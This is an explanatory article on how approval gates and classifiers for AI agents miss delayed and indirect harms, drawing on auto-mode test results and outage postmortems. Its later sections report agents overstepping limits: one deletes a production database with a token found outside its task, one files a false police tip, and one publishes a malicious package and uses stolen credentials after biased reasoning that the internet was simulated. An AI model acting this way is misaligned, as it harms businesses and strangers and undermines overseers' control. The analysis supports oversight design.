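# Delayed and Indirect Consequences That Approval Thresholds for AI Agents Miss

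## What an approval threshold measures, and when

An approval threshold lets an AI agent act alone when an action's estimated harm is below a set level. Above that level, a person or a second model must approve the action first. This spares people from confirming thousands of harmless steps. The difficulty is that software estimates the harm when the agent proposes the action, but some of the harm may come weeks later or result from how other people and programs respond.

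*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The agent's language model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests to run a specific command, edit a file or send an email. Ordinary software carries out each request and returns the result, and the model then writes the next call. A long task can take hundreds of tool calls.

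An approval gate checks an agent's requested actions before they run. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common form: the gate blocks whatever matches a deny rule, allows whatever matches an allow rule, and passes the rest to a human. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. In some products, a second model now replaces the human, largely because people stop reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of those requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Five months later, Anthropic reported a figure of 97%.

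### The threshold rule

Write *a* for the proposed action and *x* for the context, meaning whatever the gate knows about the task and its surroundings. The gate asks for approval if

ŝ(a, x) > τ

where ŝ is the stakes estimate and τ (tau) is the stakes threshold. The estimate need not be a number. Many gates sort actions into categories, and τ is then the line between the categories that run freely and the ones that wait.

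Such a gate can fail by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false alarm). Lowering τ reduces misses but increases false alarms. No value of τ can separate actions that have the same score. If two file edits both score 1 out of 10, and one of them will corrupt a customer database next month, the gate will either stop both or let both through. Catching only the harmful edit requires a better estimate, more context for the gate, or a check at another time.

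*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much the context matters. A user asks a coding agent to remove old build files and recompile the program, and the agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`. What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. In one project it deletes a folder that the next build will recreate. In another it deletes the source code and the project's entire recorded history. If *x* contains only the request and the command, it is the same in both cases, so they get the same score.

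### Local cost and downstream loss

The "stakes" of an agent's action can mean its local harm, which is visible where and when the agent acts, or its total harm, which is all the harm the action leads to. An approval threshold based on local harm misses the rest, which may be delayed, indirect, or both.

An agent causes a delayed effect if, for example, it changes one line in a settings file so that backups run monthly instead of nightly. Nothing breaks at first, and anyone could change the line back. Three weeks later a disk fails for an unrelated reason, and three weeks of work are lost because they were never backed up.

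An indirect effect can be almost immediate. For example, an agent posts in a team's chat that a server is idle. A colleague reasonably believes the message and shuts the server down a minute later, and customers lose their service. The agent only posted a message, and the harm came through the colleague who acted on it.

Ideally, ŝ would approximate the expected downstream loss, given everything knowable when the action is proposed. In the backup case, if we assume for illustration that the disk has a 1% chance of failing before someone notices the change, and that a failure would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000, while the local cost is about zero. A large loss would not by itself prove the estimate wrong, since the same edit would cause no loss 99 times in 100. Estimating the expected loss requires a forecast, and every forecast has a horizon, which is the number of steps or length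 of time it covers. With a horizon of zero, ŝ is just the local cost. Models that predict consequences are one attempt to extend the horizon, but the gates now in wide use mostly rely on simpler proxies.

### Irreversibility as a stand-in

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files under a user's supervision, uses irreversibility to determine which actions need approval (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Every proposed action passes through an "action guard" before it runs, and the developer has given each type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible and needs the user's approval, while scrolling a page is labelled never irreversible and runs at once. Clicking a button may be either, since a button can open a menu or place an order. In those cases, a language model decides whether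 the user should approve the action.

Context therefore affects the score only in the "maybe" cases. In the others, the score depends only on the type of action, and the developer set it before the task existed. This approach takes little computation, is predictable, and protects against the mistakes a user would most regret immediately, such as an unwanted purchase. Irreversibility also captures some later harm, because an action that nobody can undo leaves no chance of repair when trouble appears. But it misses the harm from the backup setting. That edit can be undone until the disk fails, which helps only if somebody finds a reason to undo it before then.

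### Auto mode's three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of the user's approvals with a model called the transcript classifier. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers, and the first two run without a classifier call. The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions that match narrow rules the user has set. The second covers file writes and edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

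Project edits skip the check because people can review them in version control, software such as Git that records every change to a set of files and lets a developer inspect or reverse it. Skipping the check also saves time on the most routine part of programming. The exemption remains in newer versions, as Wu and colleagues describe in October 2026, although Anthropic now sends writes to certain protected paths to the classifier.

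The reasoning is sound about an edit's immediate local effect, since a source file does nothing until something runs it. But the exemption replaces approval before the edit with human review after it, and a build, a scheduled job or a colleague may use the file before anyone reviews the change. Reversing the edit afterwards restores the file but not any data that the edited program has deleted in the meantime.

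The classifier checks the actions it receives in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic tested this setup on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

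| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The rows show that careful rereading cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 calls but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

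Neither error rate is much evidence about delayed harm, because of how Anthropic selected the test cases. It took the overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so a person had already recognised the danger. The 52 would not include an edit whose damage surfaced months later and which nobody traced back to the agent. Anthropic also found that in most of the misses the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Looking further ahead would not have fixed those errors.

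More recent tests are larger but have a similar limit. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is strong evidence that routine clicking by humans is not a safer default, but the test didn't cover actions that look harmless. In separate tests, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings.

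Anthropic also retrospectively graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The harm scale ran from 0, for a fully reversible action within the local workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Grading whole sessions comes closer to measuring consequences than scoring single commands does, but it could easily miss harm that began after a session ended. Scoring reversible local actions as 0 also rests on the same assumption as the exemption for project edits, that such actions are harmless.

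These details now matter to many users. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, new terminal sessions start in auto mode unless settings or account type change that. The company advises people to keep reviewing sensitive operations themselves.

### How far ahead the classifier looks

Auto mode's classifier assesses more than the wording of a command. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier assesses the contents of the file. It treats several commands joined in a chain as one action. If a script assembles a command from pieces, the classifier works out the full command before the script runs. Anthropic designed these rules so that an agent could not hide a dangerous operation inside a harmless-looking one. The rules also partly make up for the exemption of project edits from checking, because the classifier checks an edit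 when the agent tries to use it.

The horizon in all of these cases is a step or two, and it ends when the agent itself runs something. If a colleague or a nightly job runs the file, the agent never proposes that step, so the gate has nothing to assess. The classifier's input *x* is also narrow, containing only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool outputs, which might contain hostile instructions. The input therefore includes a script the agent wrote during the session, because the tool call that wrote it contains its text, but not a Makefile that was already in the project, even if the agent has just read it.

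Later versions fill some of these gaps. Anthropic reported in August that the classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent pushes code to it. One of the newer rules blocks a commit (a recorded set of code changes) if running it would eventually send secrets outside the repository or widen what a deployment exposes, whether or not the commit immediately triggers an automated process. This rule checks for a delayed effect at the time of the proposal, but it covers only the leaks and exposures it describes, so it would miss a programming error that corrupts records a month later.

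### A million tool calls, scored one at a time

Anthropic's analysis of 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by its customers' agents gives the broadest picture of what agents do and how dangerous it seems at the time. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1, for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Deploying bug fixes and patches to live web applications averaged 3.6, the same as responding to fire emergencies, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Only 0.8% of the calls, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

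Anthropic could not link separate requests in the customers' data into sessions. It therefore had to analyse actions in isolation and, by its own account, could not reconstruct how they combine into longer sequences. Claude had the conversation only up to the call, so its rating could take account of what had led to the call but not what followed.

Ratings like these are useful for comparing kinds of action. Anthropic presents them only as comparative indicators and warns against reading any single score in absolute terms. They also support the conclusion that most agent actions look low-risk at the time, but they don't measure outcomes. Claude might rate a patch 3.6 because it considered how the patch could fail next week, or because deploying patches sounds moderately serious. The study didn't track what happened to any patch afterward, so it can't show whether the score was accurate.

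The 0.8% is just as easy to misread, because it is a share of calls and a task consists of many calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 200 calls would have about an 80% chance of containing at least one irreversible action. Irreversible actions are surely not spread that evenly, and the sample gives extra weight to work with many small steps, so the real figure for a typical task could be quite different. The remaining 99.2% of calls are not all harmless either, since they would include the backup setting and many other edits with bad delayed effects.

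Averaging also hides variation, since a group of deployments with a mean of 3.6 could consist of near-identical cases or of many trivial ones and a few very dangerous ones. To protect privacy, the study also dropped groups with too few calls or customers, which removes unusual activities first. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages can obscure the riskiest deployments and that a single error among the rare high-risk actions could have significant consequences. Huang and Zhou point out that any action-by-action check can also miss combinations of steps that are safe individually but dangerous together. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder in one call and open that folder to outside contractors in another. Each call would score low, but together they would leak the list.

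## Code and configuration changes whose damage comes later

The reports that software companies often publish after large outages are some of the best evidence on delayed effects. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft each had a worldwide outage in 2025 or 2026 that began with a change that looked harmless when someone made it. In their reports, the companies do not blame AI agents for any of the three outages, but an agent could easily propose the same kind of change, and it would be just as hard to judge at an approval gate.

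### From commit to live use

A change to a program normally goes through review, automated tests and a gradual release before everyone uses it. A company can require approval at any of these points, and different information is available at each.

When an agent commits a change, an approval gate can read the changed lines, the agent's task and the project's other files. These don't show how much traffic the live system handles, what its data look like, or which programs in other projects depend on the changed code.

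Review usually happens on a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the project's main copy. The reviewer gets a description and a "diff", a list of added and removed lines. A human reviewer may also remember things that no file records, such as why an odd-looking limit exists. But a diff leaves out most of the unchanged code, where the damage often happens. In the Cloudflare outage, the query that went wrong was old code that nobody had changed.

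Automated tests run the program on inputs developers prepared and compare the results with the expected ones. A gate can also check which lines the tests ran and apply stricter rules to code that no test reached. Even so, a line that works on one input can crash on another. Tests also tend to use simulated traffic on a limited range of machines, so a pass is weak evidence about hardware or traffic that the tests don't imitate.

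During the release, the company copies the new version to its live servers, usually a few at a time. The gate can now use measurements from the first servers, such as error rates and memory use. These measurements don't reveal faults that depend on conditions absent during the release.

In live use those conditions eventually arrive, but by then the change is no longer waiting for approval.

Configuration changes often skip some of these stages. Companies often send configuration, the settings and data that a program reads while it runs, to all their servers at once so that a new limit or security rule applies everywhere immediately. In the Google and Cloudflare outages, the data that crashed the servers spread this way within seconds or minutes.

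### Why a fault can stay dormant

A dormant fault is present in a live system but does nothing until something triggers it, such as an unusual input, a heavy load or a second change elsewhere. Until then the system behaves as it would without the fault, so monitoring has nothing to detect.

How long the damage takes to appear depends on its trigger, not on the change itself. Suppose a trigger occurs at random, on average once every 100 days. The chance that a trial of *t* days ends before the trigger occurs is e^(−t/100), which is 87% for two weeks and 37% for 100 days. If the trigger is a second change that nobody has made yet, even a very long trial of the first change will not reveal the damage.

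If a change causes no failures for three months, that is evidence only about the conditions that occurred in those months. Delayed failures are also harder to repair, because engineers usually respond to a sudden failure by undoing the latest changes, which doesn't help if the fault is older.

For a stakes estimate, the number of days matters less than whether the trigger will arrive before someone finds the fault. A rough formula for the expected loss is

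E[L] ≈ p_fault × p_trigger × L

where p_fault is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, p_trigger is the chance that the trigger comes before a repair, and L is the loss if it does. With invented figures of 1 in 1,000, 50% and $10 million, the expected loss is $5,000, although the local cost is zero. Reading the code helps mainly with p_fault. The other two numbers depend on what happens around the code after its release, and on how many people and programs rely on it.

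### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. When a customer's program sends a request, a Google program called Service Control checks that the request is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. On 29 May 2025, according to Google's incident report, the company added another quota check to Service Control. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces the full report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

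The new code did not handle empty fields. An empty field would cause it to try to read a value that did not exist, crashing Service Control. Google released the code region by region without trouble, but the rollout did not test the faulty part, which would run only after a particular kind of policy change that nobody made during the release.

The trigger came two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, when a policy update with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. The database copied the update around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

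Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had used the new check's built-in off switch to disable it everywhere. Most regions then recovered, but in us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Google's first summary, reposted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), puts the incident at three hours. Pingoru's outage tracker page, *Google Cloud incident* (2025), gives 7 hours 27 minutes until Google marked it resolved.

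The failure also spread to companies that build on Google's services. The code-hosting company GitLab had nearly three hours of disruption, and its website-hosting service went down completely, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also disabled the system for posting notices.

In its first summary, Google blamed an "invalid automated quota update", but automated updates don't necessarily involve AI, and the full report doesn't mention an AI agent.

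An approval check could have examined either of the two changes. To catch the problem on 12 June, it would have had to connect a blank field in a table of quotas with code that Google had released two weeks earlier. The fault was easier to find in May, because the new code itself lacked the necessary error handling. Google has since promised to improve its static analysis, which inspects code without running it. It also says that a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the problem before it reached customers. That seems plausible, although someone would still have had to try a policy with blank fields while the new code was limited to those few projects.

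### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. Users of the database could already read certain underlying tables, and the change let them see the descriptions of those tables too. The engineers wanted to make the database more secure and reliable by controlling access more finely, and the change worked as they intended.

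Every five minutes, another program queried the same database to build a list of "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, but didn't specify which database the table was in. Before the change, this made no difference because only one copy of the table was visible. Afterwards, the query also returned the columns of the underlying copy, and the resulting file more than doubled in length.

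Cloudflare's systems sent the file to every machine in the network. The software on those machines had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, and doubling that gives only 120, so the published figures don't fully explain how the file passed 200.

Cloudflare's timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28, 23 minutes after the change, although the opening of the same report gives 11:20. Even after this short delay, the cause was hard to identify because Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, so the query sometimes ran on an updated part and sometimes on an old one. The network recovered when it received a good file and failed again when it received a bad one. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which runs on separate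 systems, coincidentally went down too.

Cloudflare stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30. All systems were back to normal at 17:06. Cloudflare describes the outage as its worst since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people. A gate that checked only for crashes and error messages would have missed the wrong scores.

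Cloudflare's report doesn't mention an AI agent. The bot-detection model was not involved in the decision to change the permissions, and the failure came from the ordinary software that loaded the model's list of features.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix on the network gateway servers that connect users to its email service, Exchange Online. The fix passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a fault, which *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes as lock contention. A lock lets only one part of a program use a shared resource at a time. Under heavy load, so many parts were waiting for the lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines because they have more processor cores competing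 for the lock.

Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores. The company usually tests on older hardware to find out whether an update will overload the weakest part of its network, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). That is sensible for most faults, but it was the wrong test for this one, which was more severe on more powerful hardware.

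Microsoft (2026), in its final report of 20 November, says three conditions together triggered the fault: reduced server capacity, a shift of traffic from the Teams chat and meeting service to the Exchange gateways, and peak demand in North America. The company says the servers would have handled all three at once without the fault. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had put the lost capacity at nearly 14% and blamed an unrelated issue from the day before, but in the final report it attributes the loss to planned maintenance.

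The Teams traffic moved about 15 hours before the main failure. Some servers failed in the meantime, but Microsoft didn't recognise the larger problem until the North American peak. The system that normally protects users from broken servers then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to a healthy one, which hit the same fault. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's barriers to keep a failure in one region from reaching others also didn't work, as Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains.

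The long delay slowed recovery. Undoing recent updates had no effect because the faulty one was months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code, and they began installing it about 15 hours after the failure started. Servers that came back online failed again under the waiting traffic, so the engineers returned them to service in batches. The impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, almost 24 hours, according to the final report cited in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

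Microsoft said on 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The company had not yet finished its review, and the same statement blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, not the Windows fix. The denial is therefore better evidence that no agent triggered the outage in November than that no AI tool helped write the fix in July.

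### A workflow written with Claude Code

In a documented case from August 2025, a coding agent appears to have written the harmful change. Nx is a set of tools for building and testing software, which its makers distribute through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. On 21 August they added a workflow, a file of instructions that the hosting site GitHub runs automatically when a certain event occurs. This one checked whether the title of each newly opened pull request followed the project's format.

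The dangerous line in the workflow only printed the pull request's title. The security company Socket quotes the Nx team's explanation that the workflow put the title directly into a shell command. If the title contained a command in the right notation, GitHub's machine would run it. The workflow also used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which gave it the project's permissions instead of those of the outsider who opened the pull request. Nx's *s1ngularity postmortem* explains that the workflow could therefore reach the project's stored secrets.

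The Nx team removed the workflow from the project's main branch soon after learning of the danger, but copies remained in older branches, where outsiders could still exploit them, as Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports. An attacker used the flaw to steal the token, a kind of password, that allowed the team to publish packages. On 26 August, five days after the original change, the attacker published malicious versions of Nx. They stayed online for about 5 hours 20 minutes, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package*. Once installed, they searched the computer for cryptocurrency wallets, access keys and other credentials.

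The project's own security advisory, copied in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c*, names the pull request that introduced the workflow as the root cause of the theft.

The evidence of the agent's role is weaker. Xebia's *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent Nx hack* and a personal blog post, *Analysis of the NPM s1ngularity attack*, both report that the pull request carried the label "Generated with Claude Code". The label is good evidence that Claude Code wrote at least part of the change, but it doesn't show what the developer asked for, who chose the dangerous trigger, or how much a person edited afterwards.

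People worked on the change alongside the agent, and Xebia concludes that none of them recognised the danger, although GitHub's documentation warned about this trigger. Human approval would not have helped if the reviewer knew no more than they did. Auto mode did not exist at the time. Its newer rule against commits that would eventually leak secrets covers this kind of harm, but the classifier would still have had to detect that a line for printing titles could cause a leak.

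The Nx case also can't show that agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Datadog Security Labs' *Case for GitHub Actions security* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations have a workflow that is open to this kind of command injection or uses a trigger dangerously. Many similar faults are probably dormant now, and some will be removed before they cause any damage.

### Small changes with a long reach

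None of the four changes deleted anything or spent money, so a gate that scored only their immediate effects would probably have let them through. But some people at each organisation knew, or could have found out, how much depended on what was being changed.

| Case | How the change looked | Known facts that pointed to its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Google | One more quota check | Service Control checks requests in every region, and new policy data reaches all regions within seconds |
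| Cloudflare | Database users could see descriptions of tables they could already read | A query on the same database produced a file that went to every machine every few minutes |
| Microsoft | A Windows fix for one group of servers | Exchange Online depends on those servers and cannot switch to others |
| Nx | A check on the titles of pull requests | The workflow handled text from strangers and could access the project's secrets |

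Most of these facts were about the surrounding system, so a gate that received only the diff would have lacked them. The Nx workflow is a partial exception because its file specified both the trigger and the text it would handle.

However, reach alone would not have identified the faulty changes. Engineers presumably change programs like Service Control often, and most of those changes do no harm. A gate that has no information beyond a component's importance must use the same p_fault for every change to that component. With the invented figures above, each change would have an expected loss of $5,000, so a gate with a $1,000 threshold would stop them all. Published outages can't show how many false alarms this would cause, because companies don't write incident reports about changes that went well.

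Some of the warning signs were more specific, and a gate could have checked for each of them before the change went live. Google's new code had no error handling, and the part that failed had never run during the release. Microsoft had tested its fix mainly on machines unlike its newest servers. At Nx, the workflow used a trigger that GitHub had described as dangerous.

Cloudflare's change was harder to judge because the fault was in an old query that relied on the previous permissions, not in the change itself. To find that query, someone would have had to search the company's other software for everything that read the same table descriptions.

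## Permissions and messages that lead others to cause harm

Faulty software caused the damage in the Google and Microsoft outages. An agent can also cause harm when its action works as intended, by giving someone else the ability to do damage or by sending a message that someone else acts on.

### What a permission makes possible

A permission change alters who can do what in a computer system. For example, an agent might make a colleague an administrator, open a folder to outsiders, or create a token that lets a program use an online service. None of these actions deletes or copies data, so their immediate harm is close to zero.

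The expected loss from a grant of access is roughly

E[L_grant] ≈ Σ qᵢ Lᵢ

where each *i* is a harmful action that the grant allows, qᵢ is how much the grant raises the chance that someone takes that action, and Lᵢ is the loss if they do. Knowing the purpose of the grant doesn't help much with this sum. If a token meant for changing a web address can also delete a database, the deletion belongs in the sum even if nobody has any plan to delete anything.

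The chance that granting access leads to harm depends on who can get the access and how long it lasts. The eventual user doesn't have to be malicious, or even a person. At Cloudflare, for example, an old query returned extra rows as soon as the database permissions changed.

Whoever grants access can usually withdraw it before anyone misuses it, but this helps only if somebody has a reason to check the access. The same was true of the backup setting, which anyone could have changed back.

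### The token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that those businesses relied on. The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service.

Both companies published first-hand accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It looked for a token that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request, which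 deleted the volume in nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He says Railway did not warn him during token creation that the token could also delete production volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

The accounts differ on whether a weaker token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access, and that Railway offers no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process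 didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

So both sides agree that this token could do far more than manage domains. Railway is probably right that narrower tokens existed, since it describes its own product in detail that any customer could check. But Crane's complaint is partly justified, because the three kinds of token limit where a program can act, not which operations it can perform there. The only finer control in Abdelwahab's list is OAuth, a system for giving outside apps specific permissions. PocketOS's domains presumably belonged to its live service, so even a token restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete the live database.

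The deletion also appeared to erase the volume's backups, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

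Railway recovered the data, according to a message from Crane dated 27 April that Tom's Hardware reproduces. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The final loss was therefore a few days of disruption and emergency work. Scoring similar deletions by that outcome would understate the danger, because on the Saturday nobody could say whether three months of records still existed.

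### Creating the token and using it

A gate could have intervened when Crane created the token or when the agent used it. Crane is a person, so a gate on the agent would not have covered the token's creation, but agents can create tokens too, and their requests would look the same as Crane's.

When the token was created, the gate would have had the request and perhaps the reason for it, which was to manage domains. Nothing was at risk yet. Any person or program able to read the file where Crane stored the token could later use it, because Railway accepts a token from whoever presents it. Crane could have cancelled it at any time up to that Friday afternoon, but he didn't know what it allowed. Railway did know, and listing the token's powers on the screen would have improved an estimate of the stakes more than any forecast of what a coding agent might do months later.

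The deletion was much easier to judge. The request contained the instruction `volumeDelete`, so even a gate with a horizon of zero could have stopped it for review. It was harder to tell whether the volume was for testing or live use, because the request identified it only by a code. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the error is plausible.

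Nothing stopped the request. Crane's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions warned the agent against destructive commands, but a model can fail to follow instructions. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's dashboard, but the programming interface that the agent used ran deletions immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface and now also delays the deletion of backups.

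Railway's interface also accepted the valid token as sufficient authority for the deletion, just as it would have for a company's own scripts. The grant had seemed acceptable because it was for domains, but it also let an agent delete the live database, which nobody had decided to allow.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, and to offer tokens limited to particular operations. The confirmation would take effect at the time of the deletion, while the limits would already be set when the token is issued. A token that expired once the domain work was finished would also have removed the danger.

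### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Senders usually lose control of a message as soon as they submit it. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an example involving Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it was testing on the live internet. The model was supposed to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

On 18 July, an Anthropic AI model came to a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form for a real case, beginning "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The tip claimed that the writer had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, but the page didn't contain a description of the killer.

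Anthropic had told its Claude model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the instructions did not prohibit submitting forms. An approval gate with the same list of forbidden actions would probably have let through the false homicide tip, whose direct effect was to add one entry to a database.

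An investigator would normally follow up on such a tip, but the police found this one marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and the other cases in the report as minimal. The tip is evidence that an agent's message can reach an institution that is supposed to act on it, but it did not lead to a large loss because it was marked as spam.

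The police could have wasted time on the tip for months before anyone corrected it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, after 81 days, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic could have asked them to disregard the tip on the first night, but it didn't know the model had sent one.

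An approval gate could have stopped this message without predicting what detectives would do with it. The statement was false, since a language model had not been standing on a street in Philadelphia, and it went to a tip line, which police run so they can act on what people send. A gate that treats every web form as the same type of action doesn't account for either fact. Anthropic responded more broadly, by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

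### A package on a public repository

Programs can also receive messages, and they may respond before any person has read them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 attempting a simulated hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In trying to complete the exercise, the model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software.

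The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent some of the company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get into a database there. PyPI's automated security then removed the package, which prevented further downloads but couldn't undo what the package had already done on the 15 systems.

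According to Anthropic, the model didn't know the security company existed when it uploaded the package. No approval gate could have identified the victim in advance, but it didn't need to, because someone was likely to run the package even though any particular company was very unlikely to. People publish software on a public repository so that strangers can install it, and some of those strangers will have programs that install new packages automatically.

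A gate could also have blocked the use of the stolen credentials, because the model had to propose another action to use them. The package did harm on other people's machines without any further action by the model, so there would have been no second chance to prevent that harm.

PyPI's systems reacted in about an hour, but Anthropic began reviewing old test records only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. By the next day, Anthropic had identified this incident and two others, and on 27 July it notified the affected organisations. The two it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything. The report doesn't date the upload, but the earliest of the three incidents was in April, so Anthropic took at most a little under four months to identify this one.

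The model foresaw the harm early in the run, when it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and would not be acceptable. But it then concluded that the internet it could reach was part of the simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as an honest mistake. In September, it reassessed the incident and withdrew that explanation, finding that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue with the task.

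In one experiment, Anthropic edited the original record to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran the model from points in that record. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its own estimate of the stakes would have been badly wrong, because the model kept finding reasons to treat the victims as imaginary.

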